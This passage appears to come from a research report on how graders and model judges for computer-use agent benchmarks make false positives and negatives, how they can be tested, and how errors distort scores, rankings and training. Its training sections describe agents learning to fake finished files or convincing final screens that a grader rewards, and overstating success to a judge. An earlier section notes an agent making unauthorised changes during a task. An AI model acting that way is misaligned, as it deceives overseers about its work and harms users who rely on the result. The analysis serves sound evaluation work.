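Another approach is to check each requirement with a script or a judge, whichever suits it better. *OSWorld 2.0* averages 27.25 checkpoints per task, and most are scripts that check files or the stored data of its self-hosted websites. The grader checks the final state against all of them in no fixed order, so an agent can fill in a form before or after writing the accompanying email. An agent that completes most of a long workflow gets partial credit.

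Model judges check requirements such as whether an edited image looks right or an email suits its context. They answer a list of yes-or-no questions instead of giving an overall mark. Their answers determine 11.53% of the benchmark's total score, and no more than half the score on any one task. The developers accepted a judge's prompt only after it consistently distinguished correct results from wrong ones that looked similar.

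The developers also compared four judges with people on three saved states from each of 20 tasks. Agreement on single checkpoints ranged from 93.0% for GPT-5.4 at medium reasoning effort to 98.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The judges were generally more reliable on text than on images.

Judges decide so little of the score that their errors can't change the average partial score much. If a judge got 7% of its share wrong, always in the same direction, the average would change by only about 0.8 points out of 100. But the main score counts only fully completed tasks, so a single wrong answer can change a task's result. If a task has five judged checkpoints and errors are independent, a judge that is right 98.5% of the time would get all five right in 93% of cases, while one that is right 93% of the time would do so in only 70%.

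Shi and colleagues at Scale AI describe a task that departs from the general design. The agent must read emails, pick out an approval letter from among decoys and compile a checklist from ten files. The grader compares the result with a reference file and gives only 0 or 1, so an agent that got nine files right scores the same as one that did nothing. This is a better objection than the one Shi and colleagues make, which is that a leading model scored 0 while two weaker ones scored 1. Those scores alone don't show that the grader was wrong, because a stronger model can fail a task that a weaker one completes.

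Scale AI's method starts with a rubric written by people who know the work. Developers write scripts for the items that code can check accurately, such as a row count or a required format. A model judge checks the rest, once a human expert has confirmed that the judge receives the evidence it needs. For example, in a financial report, code could check the totals while the judge assessed whether the written explanation made sense.

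The company gives a good reason to convert items to scripts where possible. Its judge scored three identical copies of one piece of work 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175, while the script gave all three the same score. But a consistent script can still be wrong, and most of the scripts in the company's test with altered documents would have given full marks to a wrong headline number every time.

Shi and colleagues also report that their scripts agreed with the judge on 99.5% of the items that the judge had passed, so converting an item to code rarely caused a script to reject work that the judge accepted. The figure excludes items that the judge failed, so it doesn't measure how often a script accepts work that the judge would reject.

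Converting rubric items one at a time can also count the same result more than once. In one task, the agent had to turn messy data into a spreadsheet, a report and slides. The original rubric gave marks for the same figures in all three files, mostly by comparing them with stored answers. Scale AI merged the repeated items and had the grader recalculate the results from the agent's own data, using the stored answers only as a secondary check.

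The judge's accuracy on the items left to it depends on what it can see. For a financial memo, Scale AI's judge gave a perfect reference answer 0.5. The software that prepared the memo for the judge had extracted the text and tables but left out the charts. The judge passed the items about the charts even though it wrote that it couldn't verify them. Shi and colleagues don't explain which other items the reference lost marks on, but its score rose to 0.98 after they added a model that could read the charts. The same change exposed a mistake in another model's memo, where one bar showed a loss as a gain, and that memo's score fell to 0.35.

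## How can a grader be tested before its verdicts are used?

An obvious first test is to run the grader on the reference solution. A failure exposes a serious fault, such as the missing charts in Scale AI's test. Passing proves little, because the reference is only one member of V, the set of valid end states, and the test includes nothing outside V. A grader that accepted every attempt would also pass.

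The result means even less if one program supplied both the reference and the values the grader expects. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study of coding agents that rebuild old software, describes such a case, in which both sides of the comparison contained the same timing error and so the two matched perfectly. The researchers noticed the error only when three language models produced identical logs that differed from the reference. They recommend working out some expected results by hand.

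### Tests for each kind of error

Finding false negatives requires correct results that the grader's author didn't produce. People can solve the task from the instruction alone, without seeing the reference or the check. Several agents can also attempt it, preferably using different models, since a single agent tends to repeat the same approach. If they all reach the same rejected result, someone should investigate, but their agreement doesn't prove the grader wrong. In the software study, three models produced identical currency figures that differed from the reference, which used a scale factor missing from the instructions. In another case, four attempts agreed, but the reference was right.

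A developer can also alter a correct result in ways that shouldn't change the verdict, such as rewriting a formula or reordering a list whose order doesn't matter.

To find a grader's false positives, the developer needs results that are known to be wrong. The simplest comes from an agent that does nothing. Harder tests include an otherwise correct result with one decisive error and a near-miss, which is a competent result for a slightly different request. Lù and colleagues tested judges on near-misses by swapping the instructions of paired recordings.

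Suppose a user asks for the total cost of travel in March, in cell E1 of this sheet:

| Row | Date (column A) | Type (column B) | Cost (column C) |
|---|---|---|---:|
| 2 | 3 March | Travel | 120 |
| 3 | 5 March | Meal | 45 |
| 4 | 9 March | Travel | 80 |
| 5 | 2 April | Travel | 60 |

The reference solution has =C2+C4 in E1, which gives 200. The next table shows how three simple checkers would grade seven versions of the file. The formula checker requires exactly =C2+C4 in E1, and the value checker requires E1 to equal 200. The strict checker requires E1 to equal 200 and every other cell to stay the same.

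| Version of the file | Right verdict | Formula checker | Value checker | Strict checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| E1 contains =SUM(C2,C4) | Pass | **Fail** | Pass | Pass |
| Reference, with the label "March travel" in D1 | Pass | Pass | Pass | **Fail** |
| Original file, unchanged | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| E1 contains =C2+C3, so it includes the meal and omits a trip | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
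| E1 contains =C2+C4+C5, the cost of all travel | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Reference, but the meal now costs 54 | Fail | **Pass** | **Pass** | Fail |

All three checkers pass the reference, but each makes at least one mistake (in bold) on the other files. The strict checker avoids the value checker's false positive but adds a false negative, so a developer should rerun the correct files after every repair. A checker that requires E1 to equal 200 and the original table to stay the same gives the right verdict on all seven files.

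Whether a check can catch a mistake also depends on the data in the sheet. Without the April trip, the cost of all travel would also be 200, and checking E1's value could not show whether the agent had limited the sum to March.

If a grader allows a margin of error, the most informative test values lie just inside and just outside it. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) uses errors of 0.99 and 1.01 times the permitted amount, among others. The same approach works for a model judge. The judge in MCP-Atlas, a 500-task benchmark of tool use, is instructed to accept numbers within 5% of the stored value. Zhang and colleagues found that it wrongly failed answers that were 4% off on 100 tasks and wrongly passed answers that were 6% off on 40. It also rejected 47 correct paraphrases and changed its verdict on 72 tasks when given the same input twice.

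### Checking the altered results

A change that a developer expects to break a result may be harmless. Zhang and colleagues made 133 cut or corrupted versions of correct solutions to command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0. The official tests passed 44 of them, but 34 of those still met every requirement, for example because the cut had removed only a line that printed a message. Only the other 10 were false positives, so counting all 44 would have overstated the tests' errors more than fourfold.

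Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, inspected the application's data separately before running the grader. In 48 AppWorld tasks, Abrich repeated the last action that changed data. The grader passed 39 of these runs, but in 33 of them the repeat had added no recorded change. The other six contained real duplicates, such as an extra payment request to a coworker. Adding a condition on the number of new records made the grader reject all six duplicates and still pass the six correct runs.

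A developer can test the altered files themselves by removing one condition from the grader and checking whether any verdict changes. In the spreadsheet example, if the developer removed the condition protecting the original table, only the verdict on the file with the altered meal cost would change. *VerifierBench* (2026) applies this test to 222 tasks, and its test cases detected all 1,410 changes to the graders, partly because the benchmark kept only tasks whose test cases detected every change.

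### What an agent can score by doing nothing

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which separates two requirements. Outcome validity means that the grader passes an attempt if and only if the agent completed the task, so a check that rejects a formula equivalent to the expected one lacks it. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure. OSWorld's request for the battery level of a machine without a battery fails this requirement, because even a perfect agent could not complete it.

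An agent that does nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent using GPT-4o had scored 35% on the airline tasks. In the tasks the do-nothing agent passed, the customer asks for something the company's policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the correct final database is the original one. Another agent, which output the whole database, scored 40% on airline tasks and 9.6% on retail tasks because a few more tasks required only a phrase from the data.

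Zhu and colleagues treat this mainly as a failure of task validity, since an agent can pass without knowing any airline rules. It is also a failure of outcome validity if the task includes telling the customer that the change isn't possible. The τ-bench team couldn't have found this fault in its review of rarely passed tasks.

The problem persisted in tau2-bench, where Zhang and colleagues found that an empty attempt received full marks on 23 airline tasks. Tests of desktop graders also need to include an agent that always gives up, because it would pass OSWorld's impossible tasks, which make up 8% of the benchmark.

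These tests take almost no effort, but only one of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed had reported a trivial agent's score. They found problems with outcome validity in seven of the ten and with task validity in seven.

A good mark on the checklist is weaker evidence than a test of the grader. OSWorld received the point for accepting every valid end state because its paper describes manual verification, but XLANG Lab's repairs in 2025 showed that many of its checks rejected some valid end states.

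### OSWorld 2.0's three stages

The *OSWorld 2.0* team combined several of these tests before releasing the benchmark:

1. A coding agent writes tests for the grader, using the scoring rubric and the expected ways of solving the task.
2. Two people independently complete the whole task. They check that the instruction and the environment contain enough information, that the rubric matches the intended result, and that the points are reasonably balanced.
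3. Several leading agents attempt the task, and the team reads the recordings for solutions and loopholes the author didn't foresee.

A disagreement at any stage leads to a revision, and the team drops tasks that remain impossible or ambiguous.

The first stage is the least independent, because tests written from a rubric can repeat its omissions. For example, if a task asks for the shortest walking route but the grader checks only the places along the way, a driving route through the same places would pass. To find such loopholes, the team also reviews graders by hand and has coding agents write tests designed to earn points without doing what the user asked.

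The third stage probably finds more false positives than false negatives. The best agent fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks, so most recordings contain no complete solution that a grader could wrongly reject. The two people's solutions are therefore important for finding false negatives, although both people may have taken the most obvious route.

When a grader scores a correct solution too low, the fix depends on how widely valid results can vary. If they vary only a little, as with small differences in formatting, the team loosens the check by allowing approximate matches or giving a model judge a narrow question. If they vary too widely to describe, the team tightens the instruction or removes the task. This rule keeps the grader from becoming so loose that it accepts nearly anything, but it also tends to remove the open-ended requests that are hardest to grade.

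### Tasks that change while the agent works

Some tests change the data during an attempt to see whether the agent notices. An agent can then appear to fail because the change happened too early or never happened. Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026), in *EnvOS*, describe five checks to run before any agent attempts such a task:

- The change happens once, after the agent's software has requested the old value, and affects nothing else.
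- The information shown to the agent matches the stored data and reaches the agent as planned.
- A scripted solution can still complete the task after the change.
- A script that deliberately lacks the required behaviour, such as checking the value again, fails.
- The grader accepts valid records of an attempt and rejects corrupted ones and near-misses.

If a check can't run, the system reports an error and doesn't admit the task. The third and fourth checks run on every generated task, because a sound template can still produce a useless example. In one set of tasks, the agent approves insurance claims after the policy's limit changes:

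approved amount = min(claimed amount − deductible, current limit)

With a claim of $900 and a deductible of $100, the claim minus the deductible is $800. If the limit falls from $1,000 to $600, the correct amount is $600, and an agent that uses the old limit wrongly approves $800. If the limit falls only to $850, both limits give $800, so the task can't show whether the agent noticed the change.

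In another set of tasks, a clinic changes the location of an appointment. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on none of the 16 tasks when nothing announced the change, but on 15 of the same 16 when the confirmation page showed the new location. The second result makes it unlikely that broken tasks or an overly strict grader caused the earlier failures.

Kadu and colleagues also tested their grading system with corrupted records. In one test, a language model designed the cases from the rules alone and the researchers built them. The system accepted all ten valid records and none of the 26 corrupted ones. In another, an outside model designed the cases and wrote the program that produced them. The system accepted 12 of 39 corrupted records and rejected 3 of 16 valid ones.

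That difference is a good reason to have someone else build the test cases, since developers may overlook the same faults in their tests as in their grader. The researchers dispute 19 of the outside model's expected verdicts, so the difference isn't conclusive. But they also found 11 faults through their checks and audits during development, seven of them after the faulty code had scored a model's attempt.

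### How many verdicts should people review?

Testing a grader on deliberately altered results can reveal a fault, but not how often that fault affects real attempts. Estimating an error rate requires manually reviewing the grader's verdicts on a random sample of attempts. The graders in *DocOps* (2026), a document-editing benchmark, caught 174 of 180 planted errors, and a manual review of 128 verdicts found three false positives and three false negatives.

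A small sample with no errors can be misleading. The 95% Wilson interval contains every error rate p for which the observed rate is within 1.96 standard errors of p. If reviewers find no errors in n verdicts, the upper limit satisfies

p = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives p = 1.96² / (n + 1.96²).

Dong and colleagues found no false negatives in 24 failing WorkArena verdicts, so the upper limit is 3.84/27.84, or about 14%.

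| Verdicts reviewed, with no errors | Upper limit of the error rate |
|---:|---:|
| 24 | 13.8% |
| 35 | 9.9% |
| 73 | 5.0% |
| 189 | 2.0% |
| 381 | 1.0% |

If reviewers find one error in 100 verdicts, the upper limit on the grader's error rate is still 5.4%. This calculation assumes that the reviewers are right and the verdicts are independent. Twenty-four attempts at one task mostly test the same check 24 times, so a sample should include many tasks.

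### Reviewing passes as well as failures

Dong and colleagues reviewed only failing verdicts, so they couldn't have found false positives like those Abrich produced on WorkArena's forms. Abrich took correct runs and filled in one extra field that the task didn't mention. The grader, run once after the form was submitted, passed all 36 altered runs in which the change was confirmed. A script on the page records changes to other fields, but submitting the form loads a new page, which erases the record.

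Damage can also be too rare to appear in a few runs. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, an agent passed one business task in all 32 runs but made unauthorised changes in four of them. At that rate, a set of eight runs would show no damage about a third of the time (0.875⁸ = 0.34).

Suppose a grader passes 200 of 1,000 attempts. A random sample of 100 verdicts would include only about 20 passes, so it is better to sample passes and failures separately. If reviewers check 100 of each and find 5 wrong passes and 10 wrong failures, the best estimates for the full set are 10 wrong passes and 80 wrong failures. There would then be 190 + 80 = 270 true successes, and the grader would have a precision of 95% and a recall of about 70%. Someone who reviewed only the failures would estimate 280 successes, because they would not have found any of the wrong passes.

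### When to test again

Test results apply only to the software and agents used in the test. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to live websites had broken 13 of OSWorld's 46 Chrome tasks. They estimate that this lowered one agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 percentage points. That is the largest possible effect, because it assumes the agent would otherwise have passed all 13.

*OSWorld 2.0* records the exact version of the tasks, websites, code and virtual machines in each release to keep results comparable. A correction creates a new release, and the paper advises comparing scores only within a release. This prevents unnoticed changes to the self-hosted sites, but agents can still use the open web, where pages may change.

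A new agent can expose a fault in a grader even if the software stays the same. When Abrich ran WorkArena's grader after every field entry, the grader caught an additional field if the agent filled it in first. It still missed all eight runs in which the agent filled in a text field or a link to another record last. If an agent fills in a field and sends the form in a single step, the grader checks only once, after the page has changed. The same mistake can therefore pass or fail depending on how an agent groups its actions.

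Developers can rerun the grader on their altered files whenever the grader, the software or a judge's model changes. Those files cover only the mistakes and solutions that someone has already thought of, so developers also need a fresh sample of passes and failures from each new agent.

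## What do grading errors do to scores, rankings and training?

With estimates of a grader's two error rates, a developer can work out how far a published score is from the truth. Let p be the share of attempts that truly succeed, FNR the false negative rate and FPR the false positive rate. The grader passes every success it doesn't wrongly reject and every failure it wrongly accepts, so

measured score = p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR

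Suppose an agent succeeds 60% of the time, and the grader has an FNR of 10% and an FPR of 5%. The measured score is 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.56. Rearranging the formula recovers the true rate:

p = (measured score − FPR) / (1 − FNR − FPR)

In this case, (0.56 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 0.60. The next table applies the same error rates to weaker and stronger agents.

| True successes per 100 attempts | Successes passed | Failures passed | Measured score | Share of passes that are wrong |
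|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 4.5 | 4.75 | 9.25% | 51% |
| 33.3 | 30 | 3.3 | 33.3% | 10% |
| 60 | 54 | 2 | 56% | 4% |
| 90 | 81 | 0.5 | 81.5% | 1% |

This grader scores good agents too low and bad agents too high. When an agent's true success rate is one third, the two kinds of error cancel and the score is correct, although 7% of the verdicts are wrong. When the true success rate is 5%, the score is nearly double that, and more than half of the passes are wrong.

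The correction is least reliable for weak agents. A measured score of 9.25% implies a true rate of 5% if the FPR is 5%, but 8.2% if the FPR is 2%. Even after a review of 200 failed attempts, an estimated FPR of 5% has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way.

### The share of failures that are wrong

Audits of failed attempts measure something other than the FNR. Suppose an agent scores 80%, and reviewers find that 14% of its failures were good work, the share in one audit of OSWorld. If all the passes are right, the true rate is

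0.80 + 0.14 × 0.20 = 0.828

The grader rejected 2.8 of the 82.8 successes in every 100 attempts, so its FNR is 2.8/82.8 = 3.4%. Using 14% as the FNR in the recovery formula would give 0.80/0.86 = 93%, ten points too high.

### When rankings change

If the grading error rates are the same for every agent, and FNR and FPR add up to less than 1, errors shrink the gaps between agents but don't change their order. A true gap of 5 points becomes 5 × (1 − FNR − FPR) points, or 4.25 with the rates above.

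A grader can rank two agents in the wrong order if its error rates differ between them. Suppose the agents truly succeed on 50% and 55% of tasks, and the grader never passes a failure. If it rejects 5% of the first agent's successes and 20% of the second's, their scores are 47.5% and 44%. The grader might reject more of the second agent's successes simply because that agent writes its answers in full sentences. A similar reversal occurred on AgentRewardBench, where the grading scripts ranked a Qwen agent above a GPT-4o agent that experts had rated higher.

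### Rescoring public benchmarks

Rosset and colleagues used their Universal Verifier to rescore Fara-7B and an agent based on GPT-5 on three web benchmarks. Each benchmark's own judge is also a language model.

| Benchmark | Agent | Benchmark's own judge | Universal Verifier, outcome | Universal Verifier, process |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| WebVoyager | Fara-7B | 74.6% | 37.9% | 49.0% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5 | 90.6% | 71.0% | 79.4% |
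| Online-Mind2Web | Fara-7B | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.8% |
| Online-Mind2Web | GPT-5 | 62.0% | 48.6% | 64.9% |
| WebTailBench | Fara-7B | 39.6% | 23.2% | 39.6% |
| WebTailBench | GPT-5 | 62.5% | 39.9% | 63.5% |

On WebVoyager, Fara-7B's score fell by half and GPT-5's by about a fifth, so the gap between them grew from 16 to 33 points. GPT-5 stayed ahead on all three benchmarks.

The lower scores aren't the true success rates either, because the verifier rejected about a third of the good attempts when it was tested against human labels. Rosset and colleagues treat its verdicts as the reference and report false positive rates of 23–72% for the benchmarks' judges. Those rates count a judge as wrong whenever it accepts a good attempt that the verifier wrongly rejected.

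Correcting the verifier's scores with the recovery formula doesn't work well. On one set of human labels, the verifier had an FNR of 0.32 and an FPR of 0.01. With these rates, the formula gives GPT-5 a true success rate on WebVoyager of (0.71 − 0.01)/0.67, or 104%, which is impossible. The labels all come from Fara-7B's attempts, and the verifier must have rejected a smaller share of GPT-5's successes, at most 29%.

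Annotators labeled runs of Fara-7B on Online-Mind2Web itself, but the estimated true success rate depends on which of their labels one trusts. The formula gives about 19% with the labels they chose after seeing the verifier's verdict and about 33% with the labels they chose before seeing it. The second figure is almost exactly the score from the benchmark's own judge. Both estimates are rough because the samples contain only 17 and 29 successes, and they leave open whether the original score was far too high or about right.

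An average score can also be correct when individual verdicts are wrong. For Fara-7B on WebTailBench, the benchmark's judge and the verifier's process score both give an average of 39.6%, but their verdicts differ on 24% of the attempts.

### What does a score of 90% on OSWorld mean?

Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results for the repaired OSWorld, puts Intelligence-Indeed Agent first with 90.2% as of 7 August 2026. Claude Fable 5 has 86.0% and Claude Opus 5 has 83.4%. Xie and colleagues verify a result by running the agent themselves or by getting recordings from an institution they trust. This confirms how the run was done, but scripts still grade the tasks.

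A score of 90.2% on 361 tasks is equivalent to about 35 failures. Epoch AI's reviewers judged that about 10% of OSWorld's tasks, or about 36, had serious errors. If no agent could pass those tasks, the maximum score would be about 90%. More likely, the leading agent passes some of them by guessing what the check expects and fails some sound tasks.

As agents improve, they fail less often, but a faulty check keeps rejecting the same good work. The grader in the 80% example rejects 3.4% of successes and passes no failures. With that grader, an agent that truly succeeds on 95% of tasks would score 91.8%, and 39% of its recorded failures would actually be successes. The 14% figure came from older agents, so it probably understates the problem near the top of the leaderboard.

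False positives would make the leader's true success rate lower than its reported score. If 5% of its passes were graded incorrectly and all its failures were graded correctly, its true rate would be 85.7%. One audit found no false positives on OSWorld, but it examined other agents.

The 4.2-point lead over Claude Fable 5 amounts to about 15 tasks. Each agent ran the benchmark once, and scores vary between runs, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points over ten runs of one agent and 2.2 points over two runs of another. The leader could also run code, while Fable 5 worked only through the screen. It is therefore hard to say how much of the lead reflects better computer use.

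Claude Opus 5 has a lower score, 75.7%, on *OSWorld-Pro*, where Wang and colleagues had model judges score subgoals. The scripts that gave the higher score may have missed unfinished work, or the judges may have penalized valid shortcuts.

### All-or-nothing and partial scores

OSWorld 2.0 has two scores. The all-or-nothing score, also called binary completion, is the share of tasks on which every checkpoint passes. The partial score is the average credit earned across the checkpoints. Epoch AI charts the all-or-nothing score, while Steel's leaderboard ranks agents by the partial score because it separates them better.

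Partial scores and full completion rates can rank agents differently. In the *OSWorld 2.0* paper, GPT-5.5 had a partial score of 49.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 had 48.9%, but Opus fully completed 18.2% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 only 13.0%. On Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, raising Claude Sonnet 4.6's reasoning effort from medium to maximum increased its partial score from 33.9% to 41.5% but lowered its full completion rate from 9.3% to 8.3%, a difference of one task.

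Wrongly failed checkpoints can lower an all-or-nothing score much more than a partial score. Suppose each checkpoint has a 1% chance of wrongly failing good work, independently of the others. With 27 checkpoints, a perfect attempt would lose an average of 1% of its partial score, but it would pass every checkpoint only 0.99²⁷, or about 76%, of the time. All-or-nothing scoring would therefore wrongly fail about a quarter of perfect attempts.

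This effect could contribute to the decline in full completion on longer tasks, which may have more checkpoints. In the paper, no agent fully completed any task that takes a person more than 163 minutes, though partial scores remained high. Most of the decline is probably real, because the agents also lost track of requirements and skipped checks of their own work.

A partial score is less sensitive to a single faulty checkpoint, but averaging can hide a decisive mistake, as with Scale AI's altered documents. With equal weights, an expense claim with the wrong amount could pass 26 of 27 checkpoints and score 96%. Easy checkpoints could also inflate partial scores, but 45% of MiniMax M3's runs scored zero, so few of OSWorld 2.0's points seem easy to earn.

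The all-or-nothing score is more relevant to someone who wants to hand over a task and not check it. The partial score is more useful to a developer who wants to see progress on tasks that agents can't yet finish.

The highest result on Snorkel AI's leaderboard, as of 5 December 2026, is for Claude Opus 5 at maximum effort, with 44.3% full completion and a partial score of 77.7%. Another row for the same model, effort and tool setting has 31.4% and 68.3%. The 13-point difference in full completion, about 14 of the 108 tasks, is larger than the 4-point gap between the lower row and GPT-5.6 Sol, which has 27.3%.

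Steel's notes give several reasons why OSWorld 2.0 results aren't directly comparable:

- The June and August releases have different tasks and grading.
- Claude Fable 5.1 has a partial score of 77.9% and 41.7% full completion, but Anthropic modified the tasks and grading for that run.
- Gemini 4 Argon's partial score of 69.2% is the best of three runs on the tasks that work offline.
- GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% also covers only the offline tasks. OpenAI measured it in a simulation of response times, in which Astra took about 40 minutes per task.

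### How errors enter training

Developers use graders in training in two main ways. They train a model to imitate the attempts that a grader passes, or they use each verdict as a reward in reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely.

In the first method, false positives become bad training examples. With the grader from the first table and an agent that succeeds 5% of the time, more than half of the examples would be failures. False negatives mainly discard good attempts, but they can also narrow what the model learns. If a script accepts only one of several equivalent formulas, the others never appear as correct examples.

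In reinforcement learning, what matters is how much more reward a success earns than a failure. If a pass earns 1 and a fail earns 0, a success earns an average of 1 − FNR and a failure earns an average of FPR. The difference is

1 − FNR − FPR

Random errors of either kind weaken this signal equally. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) examines whether reinforcement learning with noisy rewards collapses beyond a certain level of noise. For random errors, the formula suggests a limit where the two error rates add up to 1. At that point, success and failure earn the same average reward, and beyond it failure earns more.

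Real graders make systematic errors rather than random ones, and an agent can learn to exploit them. Suppose an agent attempts a task honestly 98% of the time and succeeds in 40% of those attempts. In the other 2%, it produces a file that looks finished but isn't, and the grader always passes it. Before training, the grader's FPR is only about 3%. But the fake file always gets a reward of 1, while honest attempts average 0.4, so training favours the fake. If the agent eventually fakes every attempt, the FPR and the measured score both reach 100%.

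A judge that accepts the agent's own account creates a similar incentive, because the agent can get a higher reward by claiming success more convincingly without doing the task any better.

### Experiments with imperfect rewards

The clearest measurement of random errors comes from coding, where tests can give nearly correct verdicts and researchers can flip some of them. The table gives results from *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026). Each number is the highest average test score a model reached during training, on a scale from 0 to 1.

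| | FPR 5% | FPR 30% | FPR 50% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FNR 5% | 0.892 | 0.905 | 0.878 |
| FNR 30% | 0.900 | 0.869 | 0.864 |
| FNR 50% | 0.896 | 0.888 | 0.781 |

A high rate of one kind of error had little effect if the other rate was low. When both rates were 50%, the verdicts were random, so the score in that case, 0.781, roughly estimates what the model could score without useful feedback on correctness. Relative to that baseline, training with both rates at 30% kept about four fifths of the benefit of training with both at 5%.

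Small differences in this table mean little, because all the runs used the same random seed and each number is a peak. The study also found no general reason to prefer one kind of error to the other. That finding fits the formula, but it applies to random flips, not to errors that an agent can learn to repeat.

For computer use, Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, trained an agent with rewards from a small model judge that saw only the instruction and the last screenshot. They estimated the judge's error rates on a separate set of tasks for each operating system, then corrected the rewards:

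corrected reward = (judge's verdict − FPR) / (1 − FNR − FPR)

This is the recovery formula applied to a single attempt. With agents trained separately for each system, corrected rewards raised success from 28.3% to 43.2% on OSWorld, from 33.1% to 44.2% on a Windows benchmark and from 8.4% to 20.3% on a macOS benchmark. The average gain was 12.6 points, 5.1 points more than with uncorrected rewards.

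The correction can't identify which verdicts are wrong. With an FNR of 10% and an FPR of 5%, the reward becomes 0.95/0.85 = 1.12 for every pass and −0.05/0.85 = −0.06 for every fail. The average reward is then right for both successes and failures, but a false positive gets an even higher reward than before.

It is therefore unclear why the correction helped. Training methods like the one used here compare each reward with the expected reward, so subtracting the same number from every reward makes little difference, and dividing by a constant mostly changes the size of each update. The extra 5.1 points may have come partly from larger updates or from chance differences between training runs.

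Sumyk and Kosovan consider false positives more harmful because they reinforce wrong behaviour, whereas false negatives mostly slow learning. This is plausible for a judge that sees only the last screen, since an agent could learn to reach a convincing screen without finishing the task. The correction wouldn't prevent this, and the error rates would need to be re-estimated as the agent's behaviour changed.

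Another approach is to improve the judge. *Learning Proactive Verification for Reliable GUI Agent Rewards* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small judge trained to decide what to inspect on the agent's computer and when to stop. This judge, also named VeriCUA, is different from Sun and colleagues' system. The trained judge agreed with OSWorld's scripts on 82.0% of attempts, compared with 73.7% for the same model without the training and 71.5% for an older judge that read only screenshots.

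The researchers then trained the same agent with each judge, using the same tasks and settings. They counted a task as solved if at least one of four tries succeeded. The trained judge raised the share of tasks solved by 3.21 percentage points overall (about nine of 280 tasks), and by 5.40 points on tasks that span several programs, which the agent hadn't practised (about four of 74).

This is good evidence that a better judge can help, but the gain is small, and the judge learned from the verdicts of the same kind of script that later scored the agent. If the scripts reject some valid results, the judge could learn to reject them too, and the agent would score higher for avoiding them.

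Developers can also reward individual steps, which gives the agent more feedback on a long task. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) reports that GUI-Shepherd, a 2025 model that scores each step, raised success on AndroidWorld by 7.7 points. However, a judge with a fixed idea of the right steps would penalize other valid routes.

### Comparing several attempts

A judge may find it easier to choose the best of several attempts than to decide whether one attempt succeeded. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, used this idea in Behavior Judge, which works in three steps:

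1. The agent attempts the task several times, usually ten, each time from the same starting state.
2. A model describes what each action changed, using screenshots from before and after it. For a click, the first screenshot has a marker at the point clicked, and the model also gets a close-up of that area three seconds later.
3. Another model reads the descriptions of all the attempts, with the first and last screenshot of each, and picks the best attempt.

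The close-ups help catch actions that had no effect. For instance, an agent may proceed as if it had saved a file when its click missed the Save button.

| OSWorld success rate | GPT-5 Mini | GPT-5 | GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One attempt | 49.8% | 62.6% | – |
| Best of ten, each scored separately by WebJudge | 50.4% | – | – |
| Best of ten, chosen by Behavior Judge | 60.2% | 69.9% | 72.6% |

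With GPT-5 Mini, scoring the attempts separately with the adapted WebJudge added almost nothing to the success rate of a single attempt, while comparing them with Behavior Judge added 10.4 points. WebJudge scored each attempt from 1 to 5, so it may have given many attempts the same score, and the researchers broke ties at random. Behavior Judge also used different descriptions of the attempts, so comparing them may explain only part of its advantage.

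Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues say that a score of 72.6% surpasses human performance of 72.36%, but the difference is less than one task. The human figure also comes from the original tasks, before the 2025 repairs, and the agents had ten attempts at each task.

Comparing attempts suits tasks with many correct end states because the judge doesn't have to define all of them. In the earlier task of adding a note to a slide, for instance, it could choose an attempt that put the note in a comment or one that put it in the speaker notes. A script that accepts only one of those places could fail the chosen attempt, so the published scores may understate how often Behavior Judge chose well.

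Behavior Judge picks the best of ten attempts even when all ten fail. A developer who used that choice as a training reward would then be rewarding a failure.
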